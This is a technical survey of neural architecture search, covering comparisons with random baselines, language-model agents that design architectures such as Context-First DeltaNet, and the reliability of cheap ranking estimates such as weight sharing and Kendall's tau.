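Papers on architecture search often compared their methods with random choice, but not always thoroughly. DARTS was compared with the best of 24 random networks on images and the best of 8 on text. An earlier paper by another group used a single random network. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random choice about as much computing as DARTS and the same shortcuts.

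They used the DARTS search spaces and two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 for images and the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, for language modelling. Their simpler method picks architectures at random and stops the weak ones early. Every candidate trains for one pass through the data, the best quarter train for four times as long, and so on. This let them try over 300 candidates on text and over 700 on images. Their other method scores random architectures with weight sharing, in which all the candidates share a single set of weights, so scoring each one takes less than a minute.

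| Method | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, as run by Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random choice with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random choice with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |

Most of DARTS's lead over random choice disappeared. On text, random choice with weight sharing did slightly better, but not reliably, since a repeat with different seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5. On images, the same method averaged 2.92 percent error over six runs, so DARTS kept a small advantage. A network with a hand-designed cell and a more elaborate output layer beat all of them on text, with a perplexity of 54.4. Li and Talwalkar thought the same output layer would probably improve their own network too.

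They also checked twelve papers from major conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that none provided everything needed to repeat its search exactly. Most reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search. A second run can change the perplexity by a whole point, so a half-point difference between two methods is very weak evidence that one is better.

A broader test came from Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination they ran the search eight times, drew eight architectures at random from the same space, and trained all sixteen in the same way. They then calculated the relative improvement

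100 × (A<sub>search</sub> − A<sub>random</sub>) / A<sub>random</sub>

where the A's are average accuracies. This is an easier test than Li and Talwalkar's, because a method has to beat only the average random network and not the best of several hundred.

Even so, the searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations. The difference ranged from −3.44 to +2.87 percent, with a median of about +0.24. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets. DARTS was 0.32 percent better than random choice on CIFAR-10 and 0.13 percent worse on a set of sports photographs. The methods did somewhat better on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because their inventors had tuned them on it.

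Training methods affected accuracy more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS architectures with and without the usual extras, such as hiding patches of the training images, training for longer and widening the layers. Accuracy rose by over 3 percentage points between the simplest recipe and the fullest, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15 percent, a quarter of a point below the best published result. A paper that introduced both a new search method and a better training recipe could easily attribute the recipe's gains to the search.

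The outer structure, which people had also designed, mattered more than the operations the search chose between. When Yang and colleagues replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately worse set, including large plain convolutions that use many parameters for little benefit, the average accuracy of random networks fell by just 0.18 points. Changing the number of stacked cells, which a person sets by hand, had a much larger effect.

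In their most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The average accuracy was 97.03 percent, with a low of 96.18 and a high of 97.56. A perfect search among those networks would have gained about half a point over picking one at random, and part of that gain would have been luck. When they trained 32 networks twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.48, where 1 means complete agreement.

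People had designed a space in which nearly every network was good, so searching it could add little. The DARTS baseline had 3.29 percent error, or 96.71 percent accuracy, which is below the average accuracy of these 214 random networks. The gap suggests that the original comparison was too easy, though different training code may explain some of it.

Search can still beat random choice. Yang and colleagues left out methods that needed more than four GPU-days, and Real and colleagues found that their much larger searches beat random choice. Zoph and Le also reported a clear advantage for search on their language-model component. When Zoph and colleagues searched for cells instead, the advantage shrank, which they took as a sign that the new space was well constructed. In Primer's space, where most random programs break within minutes, random choice would have been a very weak competitor.

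These tests also don't rule out better architectures outside the spaces they covered. For example, none of the seven DARTS operations is attention, so none of the 10<sup>18</sup> pairs is a Transformer. Searches of narrow spaces gave reliable but small gains. Open spaces can contain surprising designs, but searching them required either a human design to start from or tiny problems. A superintelligence that could only search the DARTS space more cleverly would gain very little. To find a much better architecture, it would have to choose a better space or search an open one with far fewer trials.

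### Where these methods stand in 2026

The older methods are still in use. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) presents DARTS as the basic gradient method and describes most such methods as searching only within a cell. In at least one recent system, however, a language model designs the search space.

That system is AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes architectures and training recipes, up to eight at a time, and receives their scores after short training runs. After at most 160 trials, the best design becomes the seed. The model then divides the seed into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative parts for each. That allows up to 8<sup>20</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>18</sup>, roughly as many as the DARTS pairs. The evolution method of Real and colleagues then searches these combinations for up to 160 more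 trials.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks, including images, sound, heart recordings and the outcomes of chess games. It beat the best published results they compared it with on 11 of them. The language model's seed design already beat those results on 10 tasks, so most of the wins did not depend on the classical evolutionary search. That search still improved on the seed in 15 of the 17. The largest gain was on an image task called Spherical, where the error fell from 45.1 to 38.7 percent. On some tasks the change was negligible.

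Jeong and colleagues found that the language model improves its designs quickly and then stalls, and that switching to evolution then improves them further. The main results come from one run per task, which is weak evidence for the smaller differences. The networks also had to fit on a single GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory, so they were far smaller than current language models.

The search space still has to be well designed. In a preliminary version, giving every operation its own slot produced up to 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, far too many to search, so Jeong and colleagues had the model write larger parts that made sense as units. All five language models they tried could design a decent seed, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to produce a usable search space.

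## Language-model agents as designers of architectures

In AgentNAS, a language model wrote a menu of parts and an older search method chose from it. Other groups have dropped the menu and use agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents write each candidate in code, train it, and use the result to decide what to try next. The search space is then any program the agent can write, which includes every architecture discussed so far. Agents have found some real improvements this way, but most of their proposals are close to published work.

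### The loop and its simplest version

Karpathy released a minimal version of such a system, *autoresearch*, in 2026. The agent starts with a working program that trains a small language model on one GPU. As Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe it, the agent changes the program, runs it for five minutes and then keeps or undoes the change. Written out in full, the loop has five steps:

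1. The agent reads the current program and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a change and writes the code for it.
3. The program trains a new model from scratch for five minutes.
4. The program measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on.
5. If the score improved, the changed program becomes the starting point for the next round. If not, the agent restores the old one.

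The score is in bits per byte, which is the sum of −log<sub>2</sub> p over all tokens, divided by the length of the text in bytes, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Ordinary loss is an average per token, so an agent could change it by splitting the text into shorter or longer tokens. The number of bytes stays the same however the agent splits the text.

Five-minute runs allow about a hundred experiments in a night. The time limit also affects which designs win, because a design that runs fast on that GPU processes more text in five minutes and can beat one that learns more from each token. Most of the improvements Karpathy reported were routine adjustments of settings. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, count two changes to the architecture among the improvements.

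Zoph and Le's controller, an example of classical search, started with no information about which choices were good and trained 12,800 networks to find out. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the research literature, so it can skip most of the useless candidates, and the projects described below trained far fewer networks. However, the open search space makes it harder to tell how much the agent's judgement contributes. Researchers could compare DARTS with random choice by drawing random members of its search space, but nobody has a sensible way to draw a random member of "all programs an agent might write".

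Chen and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They took Karpathy's set-up, extended the runs to ten minutes and replaced his single score with nine targets, such as the smallest model or the least training time that still reaches a fixed quality. Six agent systems running on Claude Opus 5 competed with TPE, a classical method that adjusts a fixed list of settings. Other researchers had tailored TPE to Karpathy's original task. Each competitor had up to 100 experiments per target, and all six agent systems beat TPE on all nine targets. TPE reduced the starting model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the agents reduced it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million.

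The agents won at least partly because they could make changes not on TPE's list, such as reusing one layer's weights in several places. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the benefit of an open search space than for the agents' skill at searching. Chen and colleagues also trained every candidate with the same seed, so small differences between the agent systems mean little.

### The "AlphaGo moment"

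*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (July 2025) made the boldest claim for this kind of search. It presented ASI-Arch, a system that searches for linear attention designs by dividing the work among agents acting as researcher, engineer and analyst (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*). ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours, and its developers claimed 106 state-of-the-art designs.

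The comparison with AlphaGo is hard to defend. The rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo had won, but ASI-Arch scored designs partly on a language model's opinion of them, so a design could score higher without predicting text any better. And although 106 designs beat a baseline, there may not be one among them with an idea that, like move 37, experts would have rejected.

The count of 106 needs care because so many candidates were tried. If none of the 1,773 candidates were really better than the baseline and their scores differed only by luck, following a bell curve, about 40 would still beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations. The 106 designs may still be real improvements, but repeated training runs would have to confirm that.

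ASI-Arch's developers also reported that the number of discoveries grew with the amount of computing. That would happen in any search with a steady success rate, even one that learned nothing from its results. At ASI-Arch's rate of 6 percent, doubling the number of trials doubles the number of successes. To show that the agents were getting better at research, the developers would need evidence that the success rate rose or that the agents beat a simpler method given the same computing. ASI-Arch did show that agents could repeat the loop well over a thousand times.

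### One agent for ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin studied how an agent behaves over a long project. They put a single agent in charge of one design problem for about ten weeks. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

The problem was deliberately unusual in that the image network could use attention only to compare channels, which are the separate maps of features that a network computes across the whole picture. Attention in image networks normally compares different parts of the picture, and most published techniques are for that kind, so the agent couldn't simply copy a known one. The agent worked first on CIFAR-10, then on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and finally on ImageNet.

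On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 percent. The first idea that the agent kept accounted for 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained. It added a feed-forward part after each attention part, which nearly every Transformer has but the starting network lacked, so the largest gain came from repairing a weak baseline. The network also grew from 1.7 to 5.8 million parameters over the whole period, and Safdar and Saadeldin do not separate the effect of size from the effect of design.

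Progress then slowed sharply. Safdar and Saadeldin divide the first 42 experiments into three stretches:

| Experiments | Main activity | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | basic structure | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | training settings and number of stages | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | further variations | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

Some of the late gains may be noise. The average gain of 0.17 points is barely larger than the 0.13 points by which changing the random seed altered accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The agent never proposed repeating experiments with several seeds, although its instructions included that suggestion.

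The agent got past this plateau after people gave it access to research papers and let it make deeper changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed the code and not just the settings rose from 5 to 76 percent, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.10 to 96.59 percent, though the gain per successful experiment did not increase. People also gave the agent new instructions that encouraged novel mechanisms at the same time as the paper access and the freedom to change more code, so nobody can say which of the three helped.

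On ImageNet the agent kept only two of 18 changes, which together raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. The better one adapted Linformer, a published method for reducing the computation that attention requires, and the resulting network had 20 percent more parameters than the baseline. The next five experiments were small variations on that change, and all failed. During this stretch the agent wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation of the same block.

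### Why the agent stayed close to its last success

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this behaviour to the loop, which keeps a change only if it improves the score. In this form of hill-climbing, an agent can't go back to an earlier design and develop it in a different direction, or combine two changes that fail separately but would work together. They think some of the caution came from the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent made safe proposals for several rounds, even when the instructions allowed another bold one. It also kept returning to the same well-known papers.

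They judged how to divide the blame from one run of one agent. Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether a less greedy loop would do better. Sequential Search, one of the systems Chen and colleagues compared, uses almost the same rule as the Dublin loop, with one program and one change at a time. It came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, while a version that keeps up to four programs came fifth and fourth, respectively.

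Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoTreeNAD* that keeping more designs helped. Their system stores every design it has tested in a family tree and judges each branch by the average of its best members. Before each new proposal, it starts from the root and follows the most promising branch, so an early design can come back into use if its descendants do well. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, this method beat a greedy version that develops only the best design from each batch.

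EvoTreeNAD starts without an initial network or a human-designed search space. Its best designs reached an error of 2.05 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76 percent for DARTS. This improvement is weak evidence that the search itself is better, because a strong training recipe had already brought one of Yang and colleagues' random networks to 1.85 percent.

### Settings that reversed

When the Dublin agent moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the number of classes rose from 10 to 100 and the network grew from 5.8 million to 22 million parameters. Three of the agent's earlier conclusions about training were wrong for the new task. They concerned mixup (training on blends of two images), label smoothing (training the network to be slightly less than certain of the right answer), and drop-path (skipping random parts of the network during training).

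| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10, points | Effect on CIFAR-100, points |
|---|---|---|
| Add mixup | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Add label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Remove drop-path | +0.46 | −0.60 |

Each figure comes from a single experiment, and the one for label smoothing on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be noise. But the overall pattern makes sense. All three techniques, which help prevent a network from memorising its training images, hurt the small network on the easy task and helped the large one on the harder task, where memorising was presumably a bigger danger.

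The agent carried its old settings over to the new task and retested them only after people told it to. The network grew and the task got harder at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The reversals involved training settings rather than the architecture, but they still matter for architecture search because an agent that compares architectures under the wrong settings may reject a good one.

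### A team of sixteen

Liu, An and colleagues tried to avoid the narrowing seen in Dublin by using a team of agents. Their system, which they described in October 2026, has 16 agents that all run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each has a profile of about 2,000 words on one field, such as tracking uncertain quantities, managing computer memory or summarising streams of data. The agents keep private notes and can read the whole team's results. Earlier systems for designing architectures, including AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, pooled the designs of agents that searched independently.

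One agent at a time proposes a change, gives a reason to expect an improvement, and names a result that would count against the idea. Two other agents review the proposal, one for mathematical errors and one for novelty and value. The proposing agent revises it, and a separate agent writes the code. The candidate then trains from scratch, unless each training step takes more than 1.2 times as long as in the baseline. Afterwards, the proposing agent records what the result means for the original idea.

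The system decides whose turn it is with a formula that weighs past success against lack of opportunity. Each agent *i* has a score

A<sub>i</sub> = r̄<sub>i</sub> + 0.25 √(log N / N<sub>i</sub>)

where r̄<sub>i</sub> is the agent's average reward, N<sub>i</sub> is the number of turns it has had and N is the total for the team. Recent turns count more than old ones. An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the best one the team had when the turn began. Suppose the team has had 40 turns. An agent with four turns and an average reward of 0.05 scores 0.29, while an agent with one unsuccessful turn scores 0.48 and goes next.

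The starting point was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human-designed linear attention model published in 2026. The team had 80 turns, and 63 of them led to a trained model of about 150 million parameters. Every candidate had the same budget of arithmetic, which allowed GDN2 about 13.5 billion tokens. The utility of a candidate was

U = ⅓ [ (L<sub>0</sub> − L)/s<sub>L</sub> + (Q − Q<sub>0</sub>)/s<sub>Q</sub> + (R − R<sub>0</sub>)/s<sub>R</sub> ]

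L is the loss, Q is accuracy on common-sense questions and R is accuracy at retrieving a fact hidden in a long text. L<sub>0</sub>, Q<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>0</sub> are GDN2's results, and the three s values put the differences on a common scale. GDN2 therefore has a utility of 0. The team produced the best candidate, with a utility of 1.04, on turn 68.

### How Context-First DeltaNet works

That candidate is Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). The simplest linear attention models add each new content v to the memory matrix S under its label k. Models in the DeltaNet family first read what the matrix returns for that label, then store only the correction. GDN2 also has separate controls for how much to erase and how much to write.

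CFDN adds a second memory, a vector m. It contributes the same amount to every answer, while the matrix's contribution depends on the label. In the equation for a straight line, *y* = slope × *x* + intercept, the matrix is like the slope and the vector is like the intercept. The vector takes up very little extra space, with 128 numbers per head compared with 16,384 in the matrix.

For each new token, CFDN makes the two memories predict the content together and then corrects them one after the other:

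1. It computes the error, e = v − (p + c b m), where p is the matrix's prediction.
2. It corrects the vector: m′ = m + c e / κ.
3. It computes the error that remains: r = v − (p + c b m′) = (1 − c² b / κ) e.
4. It uses the remaining error to correct the matrix: S′ = S + a<sup>⊤</sup> r / κ.

In these formulas, v and S already include GDN2's write and forget controls. The weight of the vector is c, the average strength of the erase control is b, and κ is a scaling factor near 1. The address a is the label measured from a reference point that the model learns during training.

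Suppose the error is 1, with c = 0.3, b = 0.5 and κ = 1. The vector rises by 0.3, which moves the prediction by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045 and leaves 0.955 for the matrix to correct. "Context first" means that the vector corrects part of the error before the matrix does.

The order makes only a small difference to each correction. The design limits c, b and κ, so the vector can never reduce the matrix's share by more than about 16 percent, and at the start of training the reduction is under 1 percent. Small differences may add up over thousands of tokens, but it would be surprising if the order alone accounted for most of CFDN's lead over GDN2. The vector and the learned reference point probably matter too.

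### Results against Gated DeltaNet-2

Liu and colleagues compared the two designs at the size used in the search and at 1.3 billion parameters. The larger models trained on about 87 billion tokens each. Training one takes nearly 50 times as much arithmetic as a run in the search, so the team searched with small models.

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
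| WikiText, perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions, % | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Retrieval from artificial texts, % | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real texts, % | – | – | 32.52 | 33.41 |

CFDN did better than GDN2 on everything except common-sense questions at the smaller size. Most of the differences are modest, and its advantage in perplexity shrank from 3 or 4 percent at the smaller size to about 2 percent at the larger. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN led by 1.88 points on common-sense questions, but nearly half of that lead comes from one of the eight question sets, BoolQ, where GDN2 did unusually badly. GDN2's predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, scored 53.73 percent on the same questions, more than GDN2 and only 0.8 points less than CFDN.

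Liu and colleagues trained all these models with the same seed and report no repeats with others, so the average size of the differences is unknown. The consistent direction of the results makes a complete fluke less likely, but the tests are not independent because they all used the same trained models. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is also far smaller than commercial models.

The search score overstated CFDN's memory. During the search, CFDN scored 50.0 percent on retrieval and GDN2 scored 28.9. The published scores imply that this difference supplied about three quarters of CFDN's utility. The quick test used in the search gave the model the first token of the answer and continued to supply the correct tokens as it went along. In the full test, the model had to write the answer itself, and CFDN's lead over GDN2 fell from 21 points to 4. On the easiest task with texts of about 4,000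 tokens, CFDN scored 98.4 percent in the quick test and 1.0 percent in the full one. With a retrieval gain of 4 points instead of 21, CFDN's utility would be about 0.4 instead of 1.04.

### Whether the team structure helped

Liu and colleagues reran the search with one part of the system removed each time to find out which parts mattered. The last column shows how often a new design beat the earlier candidate it built on.

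| Version | Best utility | New designs that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No profiles | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private notes or history | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Equal turns for every agent | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three features help. The best utility supports this, but it depends on one exceptional candidate per run, and each version was run only once. It also depends on the quick retrieval test that made CFDN look better than it was. The other measure, the share of new designs that improved on their parents, draws on many candidates and gives a different ranking. That share was a third with equal turns, compared with 22 percent in the full system. Only the version without private notes did worse than the full system on both measures.

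Another run used only the loss as its target, like Karpathy's *autoresearch*. Its best design had a LAMBADA perplexity of 46.40, much better than CFDN's 52.33, but it did worse than CFDN on WikiText (34.59), common-sense questions (42.25 percent) and retrieval (26.73 percent). Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the loss is an average over very many tokens, and the few that contain the answer to a question hardly affect it. So a search can lower the loss without improving the model at tasks people care about. Like the other comparisons, this one is based on a single run on each side.

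### Recombination or invention

Four agents contributed to CFDN. The specialist in linear attention added the vector, building on Parallax, a model that human researchers published earlier in 2026 and that also restores an intercept. Another agent added the learned reference point. A specialist in adaptive filters then added the scaling factor, since rescaling a correction by the strength of the signal is standard in that field. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved perplexity but made the other two scores worse. A fourth agent reversed the order.

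Every ingredient has a precedent, including the order of correction. Statisticians have long fitted one part of a model first and then fitted the next part to what is left over. The combination may well be new. A reviewing agent checked each proposal for novelty, although Liu and colleagues state that their safeguards do not guarantee it. The origin of the last step is more interesting than any of the ingredients, because an agent used a failed experiment to work out what to change. A good researcher would do the same, but the Dublin agent rarely did so on ImageNet.

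The other systems stayed closer to known results. The Dublin agent found that one attention head works better than several when attention compares channels, contrary to the usual practice for images. A published network already used a single head for the same reason, and Safdar and Saadeldin list it among their precedents, although they present the finding as overturning a standard choice. The agent also rediscovered that deeper networks beat wider ones of equal size. It did not pursue several directions named in its instructions, including linear attention, until people pressed it to be bolder.

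Chen and colleagues list 32 findings from their nine targets, and many of them resemble published methods. In the search for the smallest model, for example, agents stored a single layer and applied it eight times in a row, an arrangement known as a looped Transformer. They then let the model learn how strongly the layer should act on each pass. Researchers had published a similar adjustment for the same problem a few months earlier, but theirs depended only on the number of passes.

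These findings had some value beyond the task that produced them. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the collected ideas and let it combine them in a model of the original size, the score after an hour of training improved from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte. They state explicitly that their study does not assess scientific novelty.

Some systems check whether a design is new, but they compare it only with their own earlier designs. In HypoExplore, an agent system for designing image networks, a language model rejects any proposal that is too similar to one the system has already tried. This prevents repetition within a run, but a design can pass the check even if it was published years earlier. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, report that the accuracy of the system's designs on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.91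 to 94.11 percent. The starting accuracy was very low, since guessing gives 10 percent.

It is hard to tell whether an agent worked out a method or remembered it. The language models learned from large amounts of published research, and several of these systems could also search the literature. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether their agent's rediscoveries reflect real insight or patterns from its training data. An agent that rebuilds a known method from memory hasn't shown that it could find a new one.

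Human progress in linear attention has also come mostly from small steps. DeltaNet corrected what was stored in memory instead of only adding to it, Gated DeltaNet added a way to forget, and GDN2 separated erasing from writing. CFDN is a step of about the same size, so it is good evidence that agents can do ordinary architecture research but little evidence that they can find designs people would not. GDN2 and Parallax both appeared in 2026, so human researchers had less than a year to combine them before the agents did.

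## How designs are scored cheaply, and how the scores mislead

Most of the searches described so far relied on estimates that take little compute, such as the score of a small or briefly trained model. Such an estimate can be badly wrong about a candidate's final loss and still be useful. If it overstates every candidate's loss by 0.3, it still ranks the best one first. A search mainly needs the right order, so researchers judge these estimates by how well they rank candidates.

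### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of ranking quality is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of candidates and checks whether the cheap estimate and full training agree on which of the two is better. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* candidates. If C pairs agree and D disagree, then

τ = (C − D) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Tau (τ) is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when the estimate does no better than chance, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the estimate orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly.

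Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, trained more than 40 versions of the Transformer at Google. They published each version's loss after an eighth of the training and again at the end, so the early loss can serve as a cheap estimate of the final one. Here are five of the versions:

| Design | Early loss | Final loss | Early rank | Final rank |
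|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward part | 2.127 | 1.789 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch Transformer, which has many feed-forward parts and uses one per token | 2.135 | 1.758 | 2 | 1 |
| Transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers | 2.181 | 1.874 | 3 | 5 |
| Standard Transformer | 2.182 | 1.838 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixture of softmaxes, which blends several output predictions | 2.227 | 1.821 | 5 | 3 |

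Five candidates make ten pairs, and the early and final rankings disagree on four of them. SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer swap places. Transparent attention starts ahead of both the standard Transformer and the mixture of softmaxes but ends behind both, and the mixture of softmaxes also overtakes the standard Transformer. The rankings agree on the other six pairs, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Ranking by early loss orders 60 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with an expected 50 percent from random guessing.

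This is a deliberately bad case, made of designs whose order changes. For twelve versions in the same table that differ only in the function inside the feed-forward part, tau is about 0.92. An estimate's tau therefore depends on which candidates are being compared, and a high tau for similar designs doesn't guarantee a high one for designs that differ more. Some disagreements are also just noise. Transparent attention's early lead over the standard Transformer was 0.001, while its own repeated runs varied by about 0.014.

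Many papers instead report Spearman's rho, which compares positions in the two lists and is usually higher than tau. For the five designs above, rho is 0.5. A rho of 0.75 can seem close to perfect when tau for the same two lists is only 0.56.

### Shorter training and smaller datasets

Among the estimates that save compute, ordinary training with fewer steps or less data uses the most. It runs the candidate through the usual training code and measures its actual loss. Unlike most estimates that use less compute, it reflects how the design learns, but an early lead can disappear, as GELU's did in Shazeer's experiment.

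One reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Most training recipes lower it towards the end. Large steps keep the weights jumping around a good solution, and some of the loss disappears only when the steps shrink. Some designs can benefit from this more than others, so stopping a run while the learning rate is still high may favour the worse design.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that early loss can mislead researchers comparing optimizers, the rules that turn the direction of improvement into a change in the weights. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell. In one case, changing a single setting made the loss fall faster early on but level off too soon. Researchers use the same test to compare architectures.

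Short runs that complete their own learning-rate schedule avoid part of the problem. But they still use less data, and the best choice can depend on the amount of data. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the Muon optimizer performed best when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. A search that tested only at the lower ratios would have picked Muon, even if it ran each comparison carefully.

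### Extrapolated learning curves

Instead of using the loss at the point where training stopped, researchers can fit a curve to the readings so far and predict where it will end up. A common choice is the power law

L(*t*) = β + α*t*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *t* is the number of steps, β is the level that the loss approaches, and α and *b* describe how far away it starts and how fast it gets there. Each time the number of steps doubles, the distance to β shrinks by the same factor.

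Suppose a design's loss is 3.00 after 1,000 training steps, 2.60 after 2,000 and 2.40 after 4,000. The first doubling gained 0.40 and the second 0.20. If every further doubling gains half as much as the one before, the remaining gains add up to 0.20, and the loss approaches 2.20. Suppose noise made the last reading 2.42 instead. The second gain is then 0.18, which is 0.45 times the first, and the predicted limit is 2.27. An error of 0.02 in the reading causes an error of 0.07 in the forecast, which is larger than the difference between many competing designs. The forecast also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which a falling learning rate can change.

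Extrapolation works better as a correction to other evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, tested such a method on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 small image networks. Other researchers had already trained every network in it, so the true ranking is known. The method has four steps:

1. It ranks all the networks with five scores that need no training.
2. It trains about 1,000 of them, spread evenly over that ranking, for 30 of the usual 200 passes through the data.
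3. It extrapolates their learning curves and works out how far the first ranking was off for each one.
4. It learns to predict that error from the network's design, and corrects the ranking of the networks it didn't train.

On CIFAR-100, the method chose a network with 71.09 percent accuracy using the first ranking and one with 73.32 percent using the correction. The best network it could have chosen had 73.37 percent accuracy.

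The result was much weaker elsewhere. In the DARTS space, the correction raised rho from 0.470 to 0.516, which was no better than ranking the networks by their number of parameters. The improvement vanished when the researchers shuffled which curve belonged to which network, so the curves did carry some information. On a collection of recurrent networks for language, the method did poorly at both stages. The method takes about 1 percent of the compute needed to train a whole collection, which for a collection of 15,625 networks is still about 150 full training runs.

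### Weight sharing

Weight sharing avoids training each candidate separately. A program builds one large network that contains every operation in the search space, and each candidate is a path through it. For each batch of training data, the program picks a candidate, usually at random, and trains only the parts on its path. Afterwards it can test any candidate with these shared weights. This cut the computation needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one.

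However, the shared weights are a compromise. A convolution used by thousands of candidates has to work tolerably in all of them, whereas one trained for a single network would fit that network. The compromise may suit some candidates much better than others.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, measured how much weight sharing distorts the ranking of designs. They made a search space of only 32 recurrent language networks and trained each one separately with ten different seeds, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. Then they ranked the same 32 by weight sharing, also ten times. The average tau between the two rankings was −0.004, so the shared weights gave no useful information about the order. In a typical run, the network that weight sharing ranked first was actually sixth best.

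Image networks did better, but the ranking got worse as the space grew:

| Nodes per cell | Kendall's tau with weight sharing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.214 |
| 6 or 7 | about 0.2 |

Yu and colleagues also compared whole searches with random choice, much as Li and Talwalkar did in the same year. They ran three weight-sharing methods, DARTS, ENAS and NAO, ten times each and compared the results with single networks chosen at random. On language, the random networks had an average perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On images, the three methods beat random choice by less than half a percentage point.

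To find out whether the search methods or the scores were at fault, the researchers gave ENAS and NAO the true accuracies from a table of 423,624 fully trained networks instead of the shared-weight scores. NAO's chance of beating a random search of the same length rose from 62 to 92 percent, and that of ENAS rose from 7 to 90 percent. The search methods were adequate, but using the shared-weight scores had led to worse designs.

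How much weight sharing distorts the rankings of designs depends on how the shared network is trained. An earlier study by Bender and colleagues found a strong correlation between architectures' scores with shared weights and their scores when trained separately. That study used a different training scheme, on images, and sampled few architectures. Yang, Wang and colleagues still list distorted rankings among the weaknesses of weight sharing, as does *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

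### Predictors and graph hypernetworks

A predictor is a model trained on architectures with measured accuracy. It takes a description of a new design, usually a list of its operations and connections, and predicts its accuracy almost instantly. An accurate predictor usually needs examples of fully trained networks from the same search space, so each new search space needs a new set of trained networks.

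Errors in a predictor's examples also carry over into its estimates. NAO uses a predictor to choose new candidates. When the examples came from weight sharing, NAO's final choice in the table of 423,624 networks was always one of the random designs it had started from, so the predictor had not helped. Yang, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of 31 predictors which found that combining different kinds improves the estimates, but the combinations studied still needed trained examples.

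A graph hypernetwork takes in a graph of a candidate network's operations and connections and predicts a value for every weight. A program then puts those weights into the candidate and measures its accuracy. To train the hypernetwork, the program measures the candidate's loss and adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights to lower it, then repeats this with many other candidates.

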